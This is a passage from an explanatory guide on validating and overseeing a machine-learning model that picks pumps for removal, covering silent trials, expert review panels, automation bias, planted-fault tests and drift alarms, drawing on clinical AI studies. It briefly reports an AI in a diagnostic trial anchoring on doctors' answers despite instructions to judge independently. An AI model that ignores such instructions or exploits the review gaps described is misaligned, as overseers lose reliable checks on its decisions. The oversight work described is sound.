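*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found that silent trials of models for predicting deterioration in hospital patients lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. Three months at the plant would include about 60 failures, which should be enough to reveal a serious fault but too few to show reliably that the candidate beats present practice.

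The plant should write its stopping rules before the trial. It might end the trial if the list arrives late twice, if more than a tenth of the pumps lack readings, or if the candidate misses at least 8 of a month's 20 failures. A candidate that still catches 80 per cent of failures would break the last rule by chance in about one month in thirty. The chance of breaking it would be 87 per cent a month if sensitivity had dropped to 50 per cent, but only 23 per cent if it had dropped to 70 per cent.

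The plant also needs a rule for when to share a prediction during the silent trial. If the hidden list gives a hot pump a 90 per cent chance of failing, somebody should tell the mechanics, and the testers can then report that pump separately.

### A trial in intensive care

A recent trial at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia followed this procedure fairly closely. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a model silently for 90 days on 1,005 intensive-care patients. Every half hour, the model used 550 variables to estimate each patient's risk of an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest. The team had set the alert threshold in advance, at the level that caught 80 per cent of emergencies in older records.

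The model caught 73 per cent of the 99 emergencies in the trial at least an hour ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 64 to 81 per cent, so the fall from 80 per cent may be due to chance. The hospital's existing automated tool caught 39 per cent. The new model raised more alerts than that tool, but would still have caught 61 per cent if its threshold had been set to produce the same number of alerts. Only about one alert in 25 was followed by an emergency within a day, so the hospital would have to think carefully about how to show the alerts.

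The trial also exposed integration problems. Requests for patient data sometimes failed, and the system then used the last values it had. Most runs took under 15 minutes, but 18 took longer than the half hour between predictions. A version with only 12 variables caught 69 per cent of emergencies, which was not a statistically significant difference from the full model. Such a small model might suit a plant with unreliable sensors, since fewer inputs can go missing.

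Clinicians also named high-risk patients at meetings twice a day, but they anticipated only 23 per cent of the emergencies. This comparison may be unfair to them, because if they identified a child early and their care prevented an emergency, it wasn't counted.

### Pumps that never had the chance to fail

The plant has the same problem whenever its mechanics remove a pump that the candidate would have left in place. The table shows one month of a silent trial, including facts that nobody at the plant can observe.

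| Who would remove the pump | Pumps | About to fail | What the plant observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics and candidate | 50 | 11 | Wear, on inspection |
| Candidate only | 65 | 5 | 5 failures in service |
| Mechanics only | 43 | 3 | Wear, on inspection |
| Neither | 1,842 | 1 | 1 failure in service |

When the mechanics and the candidate agree, their decisions cost the plant the same, so the comparison depends on the 108 pumps where they disagree. Only the candidate would have removed 65 of these pumps, which stayed in service, and 5 failed. Removing all 65 would have saved 500 units by preventing those failures and cost 120 units for 60 needless removals, a net saving of 380 units.

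The other 43 pumps went to the workshop, so none of them could fail in service. If 3 were about to fail, leaving all 43 in place would have cost 300 units and saved 80 on needless removals, a net loss of 220. The candidate would then be 380 − 220 = 160 units cheaper overall than the mechanics. If 5 were about to fail, it would be 44 units more expensive. The result therefore depends on how many of the 43 pumps would have lasted another month, which nobody could observe once they were removed (statisticians call this a missing counterfactual outcome).

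Inspecting the bearings narrows the range of plausible failure counts but does not give an exact number, because even a badly worn bearing may run for another six weeks. The mechanics should agree before the trial how much wear indicates an imminent failure. The plant can then calculate the loss at the lowest and highest plausible counts, and be confident in the result if the candidate system passes at both.

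*AI as an intervention* recommends combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation, which estimates what would have happened under a different decision by using past cases where someone made that decision. The plant could look for pumps with similar readings that mechanics had left in place. If 7 per cent of those failed, it would expect about 3 failures among the 43. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced the mechanics. If mechanics removed some pumps because of an odd sound that nobody recorded, the pumps they left in place are not really comparable.

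The same gap affects social services. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a silent trial of a model that listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year. Of these, 22 later used homelessness services, about as many as the developers expected. But 12 of the 100 had received rental assistance under the existing system, and some of them might have become homeless without it. If the assistance did no harm, between 22 and 34 people would have used homelessness services had no one received it.

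### What people do with the output

A silent trial can't show how people would respond to the system's output, because nobody sees it. After their trial in Zurich, McMahon and colleagues tested whether reminder calls to high-risk patients would reduce missed appointments. On calling days they chose at random which of these patients to phone. Of the 274 patients they phoned, 21.9 per cent missed their appointments, compared with 22.0 per cent of 460 who got no call. Staff failed to reach 42 per cent of the patients they phoned. Patients who answered attended more often than those who didn't, but people who answer the phone may be more reliable anyway.

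A more encouraging example is a system that uses a language model to find side effects of cancer treatment in clinical notes. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system did worse in a silent run on 884 notes than it had on stored notes. In a separate randomised experiment, 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without its help. With its help, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and the staff agreed with one another more often.

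However, agreement between people and a system is hard to interpret. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that it may reflect good judgement or too much reliance on the system. If the mechanics removed every pump on the list, the plant would not know whether they had assessed the pumps themselves or just followed the list.

### Limited live use

The next step is to let people act on the system's output in a small part of the operation. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot in which a person explicitly approves each action, the system has limited privileges, and staff have tested the fallback.

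The plant could begin with pumps that have a backup and carry nothing hot. Mechanics might initially remove every pump that either the candidate or the present routine selects, so no pump loses the protection it had before. Across the whole plant, the numbers in the table imply 158 removals a month and one missed failure, for a loss of 378 units. That loss is lower than with either list alone, if the workshop has the capacity. But the plant would no longer see what happens when pumps that only the candidate selects stay in service, because mechanics would remove those too. The changed records would also feed into later training.

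Next, the plant could let the candidate decide alone for a random half of the pumps and keep the present routine for the rest. It would expect about two breakdowns a month among the candidate's pumps and three among the others. At those rates, it would need about two and a half years to have a four-in-five chance of showing that the difference was not due to luck. Limited live use is therefore better at revealing large problems, such as mechanics ignoring the list, than at proving a modest advantage.

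The fallback needs a test too. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* mentions a scheduler with a backup method that its developers' tests never triggered, so those tests don't show how well the backup works. The plant could practise by switching without warning to the old routine for a month and checking that the workshop still gets its list on time.

Chip manufacturers have released scheduling systems in stages. At Micron, a learned system first made recommendations in shadow mode. Engineers then decided each shift whether to follow them, and later the system ran autonomously. Seagate tested a scheduler based mainly on conventional optimisation from March to May 2022, and managers gave it more machines and more influence as operators validated its decisions. These cases show that staged release is practical, but neither company's report gives a full record of failures, so they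 don't show how often it detects a bad system.

### How close the evidence comes to routine use

The table gives the same review's full scale of operational evidence, with an example at each level.

| Level | Minimum evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Routine or sustained use | Lenovo's scheduler for laptop assembly, on 43 lines in four plants |
| B1 | A pilot, silent trial, physical experiment or controlled testbed | A 13-minute run on a welding line, handling 23 requests |
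| B2 | A test on stored operational records | Five weeks of data from appliance production |
| C | A simulation calibrated to an industrial site | A model of a cleaning station in a chip factory |
| D | Artificial cases or a simplified simulation | Randomly generated lists of jobs |

A company's system does not reach level A or B1 just because the company took part in a study or supplied data. One study took its scheduling problem from a real company where people work alongside robots, but it is at level C because it doesn't report any physical use of the schedules. A silent trial reaches B1, so a pump model that passes one is still a level below routine use.

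The reviewers recorded four learned systems at level A and five at B1. Four of the five at B1 ran on computing testbeds. The reviewers did not choose their studies to be representative, so these counts don't show how common routine use is.

Even at level A, the evidence that a system helps can be weak. Lenovo's backlog fell by 20 per cent after it introduced its scheduler, but other changes might explain some of the drop. Staff at an LG Chem plant choose among schedules that a learned system proposes, which puts the system at level A, but the reported profit comparisons come from a simulator.

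## Making expert review able to find faults

A silent trial leaves the plant with months of recorded decisions, and experienced mechanics can search them for faults that the first two checks would not find. But reviewers also miss many faults, and a system's answer can sway even people who know it may be wrong. The plant therefore has to design the review carefully and measure how many faults its reviewers catch.

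### What experts can add

Much of what experts know reaches the rulebook late or never. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* describes a gas-turbine repair process whose manual covers standard damage but can miss rare or complex defects. Engineers judge those defects from experience, and they usually add what they learn to the manual only every one or two years. A knowledge check based on that manual could be two years behind what the engineers know. At the pump plant, a mechanic might know that the pumps by the loading dock shake whenever a lorry passes, and see at once that six of them do not belong on the removal list.

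Experts can also recognise when a model gets right answers for an implausible reason, as people did with the asthma rule, but they are unlikely to do so by reviewing one case at a time. For example, a model that treats hot fluid as protective is right about each hot pump while the weekly checks continue, so a reviewer will see nothing wrong. Reviewers therefore also need graphs of how the predicted risk changes with each input across all the pumps. A mechanic should be suspicious if the predicted risk falls as the fluid gets hotter.

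People who do the work also know when it has changed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compares examinations that radiologists read with and without AI-supported viewing software. In feedback sessions, the researchers learned that radiologists sometimes chose the software based on the AI's first label, which was already visible in their worklist. Some read all the examinations marked "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched software for the rest. The two groups were no longer comparable, so the researchers changed their analysis plan. They could not have learned this from an accuracy score. Mechanics might stop greasing the pumps that the model leaves off its list, and the old records would then be a poor guide to how those pumps wear.

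### Choosing the reviewers and the cases

The reviewers should not have built the candidate or stand to gain from its launch. US bank regulators want the same independence for "effective challenge". The reviewers should also still do the work themselves. The plant might choose two of its own mechanics and one from another site, since people who trained together may overlook the same things.

The panel needs a definition of a fault. A decision is faulty if a competent mechanic with the same information would reject it. Leaving in place a pump with a 1 per cent risk of failure is the right decision, even if the pump later fails.

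For one month of 2,000 decisions, the panel might review these cases:

| Sample | Cases | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 300 | Estimates how common faults are overall |
| High-cost | All 50 hot pumps | One missed failure could scald a worker |
| Near the threshold | 50 pumps with a predicted risk between 1 and 4 per cent | A small error in the risk changes the decision |
| Candidate and approved version differ | All 60 such pumps | Shows what the update would change |

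A first approval has no earlier approved version to compare with the candidate, but the panel can use the 108 pumps on which the candidate and the mechanics disagreed in the silent trial. The panel should spend the least time on cases near the threshold, because removing such a pump costs about the same on average as leaving it. Reviewing all 460 cases at five minutes each would take each reviewer about 38 hours.

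The random sample has to be fairly large. If 1 per cent of decisions are faulty, 100 random cases contain at least one fault with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With 300 cases the probability is 95 per cent. But reviewers don't recognise every fault they see. If f is the share of decisions that are faulty, d is the share of faults that reviewers recognise and n is the number of cases, then

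$$P(\text{at least one fault exposed}) = 1 - (1 - f d)^n$$

With d at 70 per cent, 300 cases give an 88 per cent chance of exposing at least one fault. Bringing that chance back to 95 per cent would take about 430 cases.

A review that finds no faults can still miss many. If reviewers who recognise 70 per cent of faults find none in 300 cases, the plant can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault rate is below about 1.4 per cent, which could still mean 28 faulty decisions a month.

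Targeted samples find more faults per hour. Suppose 20 of the month's 2,000 decisions are faulty and 12 of those are among the 160 targeted cases. A random 160 would contain one or two. However, the fault rate in the targeted cases is 7.5 per cent, and applying it to all 2,000 decisions would give an estimate of 150 faults instead of 20. The plant can combine the samples by counting each targeted fault once and scaling up only the faults in random cases outside the targeted groups. About 276 of the 300 random cases fall outside them, so each represents roughly seven decisions. If the panel found one fault there, the estimate would be 12 + 7 = 19, but by chance it could easily have found none or two, which would make the estimate 12 or 26.

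Medical researchers make the same correction. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested radiologists on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, then reweighted the results to match a screening population in which 0.6 per cent of women have cancer.

### Judging first and looking second

For each case, a reviewer should first see the pump's readings and history without seeing the system's output or knowing whether the pump failed. The reviewer writes down whether to remove the pump, how likely it is to fail and why, then sees the system's answer and records a final judgement. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* used this procedure with six intensive-care doctors. They checked each X-ray for a collapsed lung and recorded their finding, then saw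 the AI's heat map and recorded a final diagnosis.

The order matters because of anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Researchers measure the pull with the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. If a mechanic first puts a pump's risk at 3 per cent, the system puts it at 0.5 per cent, and the mechanic settles on 1.75 per cent, the weight is 0.5. The mechanic's estimate has also fallen below the 2 per cent threshold, so a panel that logged only final judgements would record no disagreement about this pump.

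Experts who see a system's prediction can realistically be expected to give it about half the weight in their own estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI predictions. The AI's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence was stronger under time pressure. This can be sensible in everyday work, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either, but it is harmful in a review, where the panel is there to give an opinion that doesn't depend on the system.

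Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's does not seem to make people more accurate. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked through diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Both did better than the 75 per cent that doctors achieved without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first were significantly better, by about 9 percentage points. The AI was usually right in this trial, so being swayed by it helped. A review panel would record its judgement first for a different reason, to preserve evidence of where the system might be wrong.

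If a plant uses AI to help with the review, the AI should not see the mechanics' answers either. In the trial, the AI seemed to anchor on a doctor's answers when it received them together with the case, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first.

When a reviewer's first judgement differs from the system's decision, the panel should log both answers, the reasons and what an investigation found. The system may be wrong, the reviewer may be wrong, both decisions may be defensible, or the records may lack something that a person at the pump would notice. If a reviewer changes their mind after seeing the system's answer, a colleague who hasn't seen it should judge the case too.

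Disagreeing should not take more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If the review form needs one click to agree and a paragraph to object, tired mechanics will agree. The form should therefore ask for a short reason in both cases.

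Finally, the panel needs the power to refuse a candidate. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said that radiologists have to justify contradicting the AI to the referring doctors. Mechanics would feel similar pressure if managers had already announced the launch date. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At the plant, a refusal should stop the candidate until the panel is satisfied that the developers have dealt with the fault.

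### How well people catch a machine's errors

Automation bias can be severe even among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI tool. Half the scans contained at least one false AI finding.

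| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with right and then wrong suggestions | False aneurysm findings that readers rated as certainly normal, without and then with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but only the aneurysm study found experts whom the AI did not sway, and there were only three of them. The AI also helped the inexperienced readers in that study, who found 69 per cent of real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong as often as the AI in these studies, so neither study reflects ordinary use.

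Doctors also miss errors in text. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary-care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two-thirds of these, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90 per cent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy. If the pump reviewers were no better, their 300 random cases would have only a 63 per cent chance of exposing at least one fault, the same as 100 cases checked by reviewers who miss nothing.

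Rosbach and colleagues found a milder effect. In about 7 per cent of assessments with AI, an expert who had been right without it followed its wrong advice and gave a wrong answer. That figure probably understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the total includes assessments in which the AI was right. But some experts might have changed their answers even without AI, since they were judging the same images a second time. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. Overall, the experts were more accurate with AI than without it.

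Other results are more favourable to reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the task. Where experts did a task from their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This supports using working mechanics as reviewers, but not trusting them blindly, because the mammogram experiment is a clear exception.

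Reviewers may even be stricter with a machine than with a colleague. Sossavi and colleagues had four radiologists review first readings by either an AI or another radiologist. When the first readings were equally wrong, the reviewers' odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI. Telling them whether the first reader was human or AI raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6 to 19.1 per cent. The study's affiliations included the company that makes the AI, but the study also found that final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8 per cent, compared with 85.0 when a radiologist did), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

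The same data suggest that reviewers are better at rejecting a false alarm than at noticing an omission. Across human and AI first readings, the radiologists reversed 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 missed cancers. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports the same difficulty with omissions. Wrong words are easier to spot than missing ones, and the paper also reports one of the best results for human review, in which checking speech-recognition notes cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent.

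A pump wrongly left off the removal list is also an omission. About 283 of the 300 random cases will be pumps that the candidate left in place. Reviewers should judge these one at a time instead of scanning a long table of pumps marked "leave".

### Whether explanations help

Many systems give reasons for their answers, but the evidence is mixed on whether those reasons help reviewers find faults. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: step-by-step reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

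Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. Neither of the other formats produced a significant improvement. But the reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, their diagnosis matched its diagnosis in about 30 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 per cent when they saw little or no explanation. When they saw a list of five diagnoses, theirs matched the AI's wrong first choice in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. Whether the explanation was correct made little difference.

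Part of the benefit came from better answers, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a plain answer. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations no longer had a significant effect. GPT-4 is also an old model, and explanations from newer ones might be more useful or more persuasive. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

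Reviewers should still see the system's explanations, because an implausible explanation can itself be a fault. But they should see them only after recording their own judgement. The plant should also test whether the explanations help them find faults. It could provide explanations for a random half of the cases and compare how many known faults reviewers catch in each half.

### Testing the panel with planted faults

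Several of the earlier calculations assumed that reviewers recognise 70 per cent of faults. The plant can measure the actual rate by deliberately inserting faults and counting how many the panel finds. Airports already test baggage screeners this way.

Real bombs are so rare that ordinary work can't show whether an airport screener would notice one. People also tend to miss things they seldom see. Threat image projection deals with both problems by adding a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports it and gives the screener feedback. At many airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average hit rate of 88 per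 cent at one European airport.

Screeners may notice some of these threats because they look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The sample deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed, and after correcting for this, 34 per cent looked wrong in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The hit rate for well-hidden real weapons could therefore be lower than 88 per cent.

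The pump plant could start with 50 past cases that independent mechanics have checked. In some, where the readings clearly show a failing bearing, testers change the system's output to "leave in place" with a believable low risk. In others, they put a healthy pump on the removal list. They mix these cases into the ordinary review without giving the panel the answers. They can also plant a fault in a whole model by training a copy of the candidate on records that make hot fluid look protective. If the panel studies that copy's graphs and raises no objection, its approval of the real candidate is weak evidence that the candidate is sound.

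The score has to include false alarms, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every fault. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recommends a standard measure of how well people distinguish faulty cases from sound ones:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A panel that catches 70 per cent of planted faults and objects to 5 per cent of sound decisions has a d′ of 2.2. A second panel catches 85 per cent of the faults, but mainly because it objects more often. It also objects to 30 per cent of sound decisions, so its d′ is only 1.6.

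A test with few planted faults gives only a rough estimate of the panel's hit rate. If the panel catches 35 of 50, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 per cent, and the chance that its 300 random cases expose at least one fault would be between 81 and 91 per cent. The result also covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, and a panel that is good at spotting bad bearings may rarely notice a sensor connected to the wrong pump.

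### When reviewers disagree with each other

A high rate of agreement can be misleading when faults are rare. If two reviewers each object to 5 per cent of decisions at random, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of cases by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the two agree on 93 per cent of cases, kappa is only 0.26, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

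Reviewers also have to judge separately for their agreement to count as evidence. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists agreed with a human first reader 92.8 per cent of the time and with the AI 80.3 per cent of the time, but they could see the first reader's marks, so some of their agreement with that reader may have been deference.

How well experts agree depends on what they are judging. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, two doctors graded each answer using a detailed scoring scheme. Their scores had a reliability of 0.91 out of 1, although graders had to reconcile large differences. The baggage screeners rating projected threats had a reliability of 0.85 on whether an object was in an impossible position, but only 0.04 on whether its shape looked distorted. If mechanics disagree that much about a type of fault, the plant should define that type more clearly or stop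 relying on them to find it.

The plant must then decide how many objections count as a finding. Suppose three reviewers each recognise 70 per cent of faults and object to 5 per cent of sound decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If two must object, the panel catches 78 per cent of faults and flags about 3 of 460 sound decisions. If one objection is enough, it catches 97 per cent and flags about 66. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult faults, so the gain would be smaller. A reasonable compromise is to investigate any objection about a hot pump and require two objections elsewhere. The plant should still consider a lone reviewer's objection if it comes with a specific reason, because only one reviewer may know about the lorries at the loading dock.

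### Keeping people able to review

If the candidate works well, mechanics will stop choosing pumps themselves, and after some years the plant may have nobody who can judge the candidate's decisions. Doctors who perform colonoscopies may have lost skill in a similar way. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites a study of several centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures that doctors performed without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients may explain some of the fall.

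The paper, published in September 2026, presents a theoretical model. Its results come from a simulation, and nobody has measured them in a real workplace. In the model, people and an automated checker both look for errors, and human skill fades without practice or training, which cost money. Extra human skill adds less while a better checker is working, so an organisation minimising its expected costs pays for less practice as its checker improves.

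In a simulation of three checkers, the organisation detects 86.8 per cent of errors with the weakest checker and 99.3 per cent with the strongest while the checker works. When the checker first fails after a long period of working, the organisation with the weakest checker still detects 75.0 per cent of errors, but the one with the strongest detects only 21.5 per cent. Retraining narrows this gap to 6 percentage points after ten periods. The organisation with the strongest checker could also detect 50.6 per cent of errors at the moment of failure by accepting false alarms on 20 per cent of sound cases instead of 5 per cent.

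These numbers depend on the assumptions. The decline may be small or absent if a tool makes expert judgement more valuable, or if training cheaply replaces lost practice. A simpler calculation in the paper shows why promising to retrain people later may not be enough. If skill fades by 10 per cent a month and new training takes four months to have any effect, then by the fourth monthly decision skill has fallen to 0.9³, or 73 per cent of its starting level. To stay above the skill level it needs, the plant would have to start at 1.37 times that level.

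Some professions already require regular practice. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. International rules also require recurrent training for baggage screeners, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. But someone has to track the practice. The FAA encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often, and three years later government auditors found that the agency could not easily tell how often they did.

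The plant could let mechanics choose removals for 200 of its 2,000 pumps, excluding the hot ones, without seeing the system's list. The candidate saves 160 units a month across the plant, so doing this for a tenth of the pumps would lose about 16 units a month, equivalent to roughly one missed failure every six months. Those 200 pumps have only two failures a month, so mechanics would learn slowly from them and should also practise on past cases with known outcomes. The planted-fault test can show whether this practice is enough, provided the mechanics take it without the system's help.

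## Approving updates at each maintenance interval

The pumps, the mechanics' work and the model keep changing, so the plant has to decide how often to re-examine the approved version and what a retrained version must beat before it goes live.

### What should trigger a new approval

| Trigger | Example at the plant | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Six months have passed since the last approval | Performance test on the new records, knowledge check and expert review |
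| Amount of use | A second site joins, and the model makes six months' worth of decisions in three | The same, three months early |
| Drift alarm | This month's vibration readings no longer look like those in the test records | Find the cause, then repeat the checks it affects |
| Incident | A pump that the model left in place scalds a worker | Switch similar pumps to the fallback at once, then repeat all three checks |
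| Retraining | The developers submit a new candidate | All three checks, plus a comparison with earlier versions |
| Supplier's change | New sensor firmware smooths the vibration signal | Silent trial with the new readings, then a performance test |

A supplier's change is the easiest to miss, because nobody at the plant has changed the model. The plant should ask its sensor and software suppliers to announce changes in advance. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract should require the supplier to keep the old version available until the plant has tested the new one.

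*High Time for Pathology AI*, a paper on AI that examines tissue samples, recommends that laboratories assess the impact of a new scanner, stain, workflow or software version, and revalidate the system if warranted, before putting it back into use. It also recommends setting two thresholds in advance, one for a warning and one for stopping the system.

It treats retraining as an option once somebody has found the cause of a problem, not as the automatic response. This is good advice for the pump plant. If vibration readings have shifted because a technician mounted the sensors loosely, retraining would fit the model to bad readings, and it would make errors once somebody tightened the sensors.

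### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares recent inputs with those from the period of the last approval. A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40 per cent of the old vibration readings were below 3 millimetres per second and only 25 per cent of the new ones are, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. The test then calculates how likely chance alone is to produce a gap at least as large as the largest one found.

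When a model has many inputs, the drift test on each one needs a stricter threshold. With 34 independent inputs, testing each at the usual 5 per cent level would give at least one false alarm 83 per cent of the time. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in an alarm for a sepsis model with 34 monitored inputs. The alarm produces a drift score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.30 counts as minor drift.

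To test the alarm on a real change, they drew batches of patients from the hospital that supplied the reference data and from a different hospital. For each batch size, they drew 100 batches from each hospital. The second hospital's score reached the threshold of 0.30 in none of the batches of 100 patients, 11 per cent of the batches of 200 and all of the batches of 500. The scores for the two hospitals already differed clearly at 100 patients, so the threshold was too high for small batches. There were no false alarms, although with 100 batches the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. The pump plant gets 2,000 rows a month, which should be enough for a monthly alarm.

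This kind of alarm monitors only inputs. If a supplier delivers seals that fail at lower vibration than the old ones, the alarm won't sound, because the readings look the same as before even though the same vibration now indicates a higher risk of failure. To catch that change, the plant has to monitor outcomes too. It could make one of the stopping rules from its silent trial a permanent alarm that sounds whenever the model misses at least 8 of a month's 20 failures.

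An alarm about the live version should not block a good replacement. Afdideh and colleagues separate the alarm from the approval decision, so their system can approve a candidate while warning that the live version is at risk. The plant should then install the candidate sooner. If the candidate also fails, the plant needs its fallback.

### Fixed and event-driven intervals

A plant could review the model only in response to particular events instead of on a schedule. This puts the effort where there is already a sign of trouble, but it relies on someone having thought to watch for the right sign. For example, a model that treats hot fluid as protective sets off no alarm as long as mechanics keep checking the hot pumps every week.

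A slow decline in performance may never cause an adverse event. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse-event reports on medical devices that use machine learning. The US reporting system cannot capture gradual deterioration, because something has to go wrong with a particular patient before there is an adverse event to report.

Calendar reviews can find silent faults, but they may come months after a fault appears. It makes sense to use both calendar reviews and reviews prompted by events. An event can bring the next full review forward, but it should postpone that review only if the one it prompted covered everything. Otherwise, a series of small investigations into sensors and firmware could keep delaying a review of the whole model.

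### How long a fault stays live

The length of the interval matters less than it might seem if reviewers miss a lot. Suppose reviews happen every T months and a fault arises at a random moment between two of them. It waits T/2 months on average for the next review. If each review catches it with probability d, it takes 1/d reviews on average to catch it, so the fault survives 1/d − 1 of them. Each review it survives adds another T months:

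$$\text{mean time live} = \frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{d} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With six-monthly reviews that catch 60 per cent of faults, the average is seven months.

| Months between reviews | Chance that a review catches the fault | Mean months live |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 7.0 |
| 6 | 90% | 3.7 |
| 6 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 60% | 3.5 |
| 3 | 37% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 30% | 8.5 |

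Doubling the number of reviews helps slightly more than raising the catch rate from 60 to 90 per cent, but only if the extra reviews are as thorough as the old ones. If the plant splits the same number of cases between two reviews, each review catches about 37 per cent of faults and the average hardly improves. If the mechanics get bored and catch only 30 per cent, the plant is worse off than before.

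The formula also assumes that every fault is equally easy to catch. If reviewers instead catch half the kinds of fault 90 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent of the time, the average catch rate is still 60 per cent. But with six-monthly reviews, the mean time live rises from 7 months to 10.3, because the difficult faults stay live for 17 months on average. The results of the planted-fault test should therefore include a catch rate for each kind of fault. More frequent reviews will not catch a fault that the panel cannot recognise, so the plant needs a different reviewer or test for it.

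The plant can also estimate the cheapest interval. Suppose a review costs 200 units, a new fault arises once a year on average, and each fault causes one extra missed failure a month, or 100 units. With d at 60 per cent, the monthly cost of reviews and faults together is

$$\frac{200}{T} + \frac{100}{12} \times T\left(\frac{1}{0.6} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

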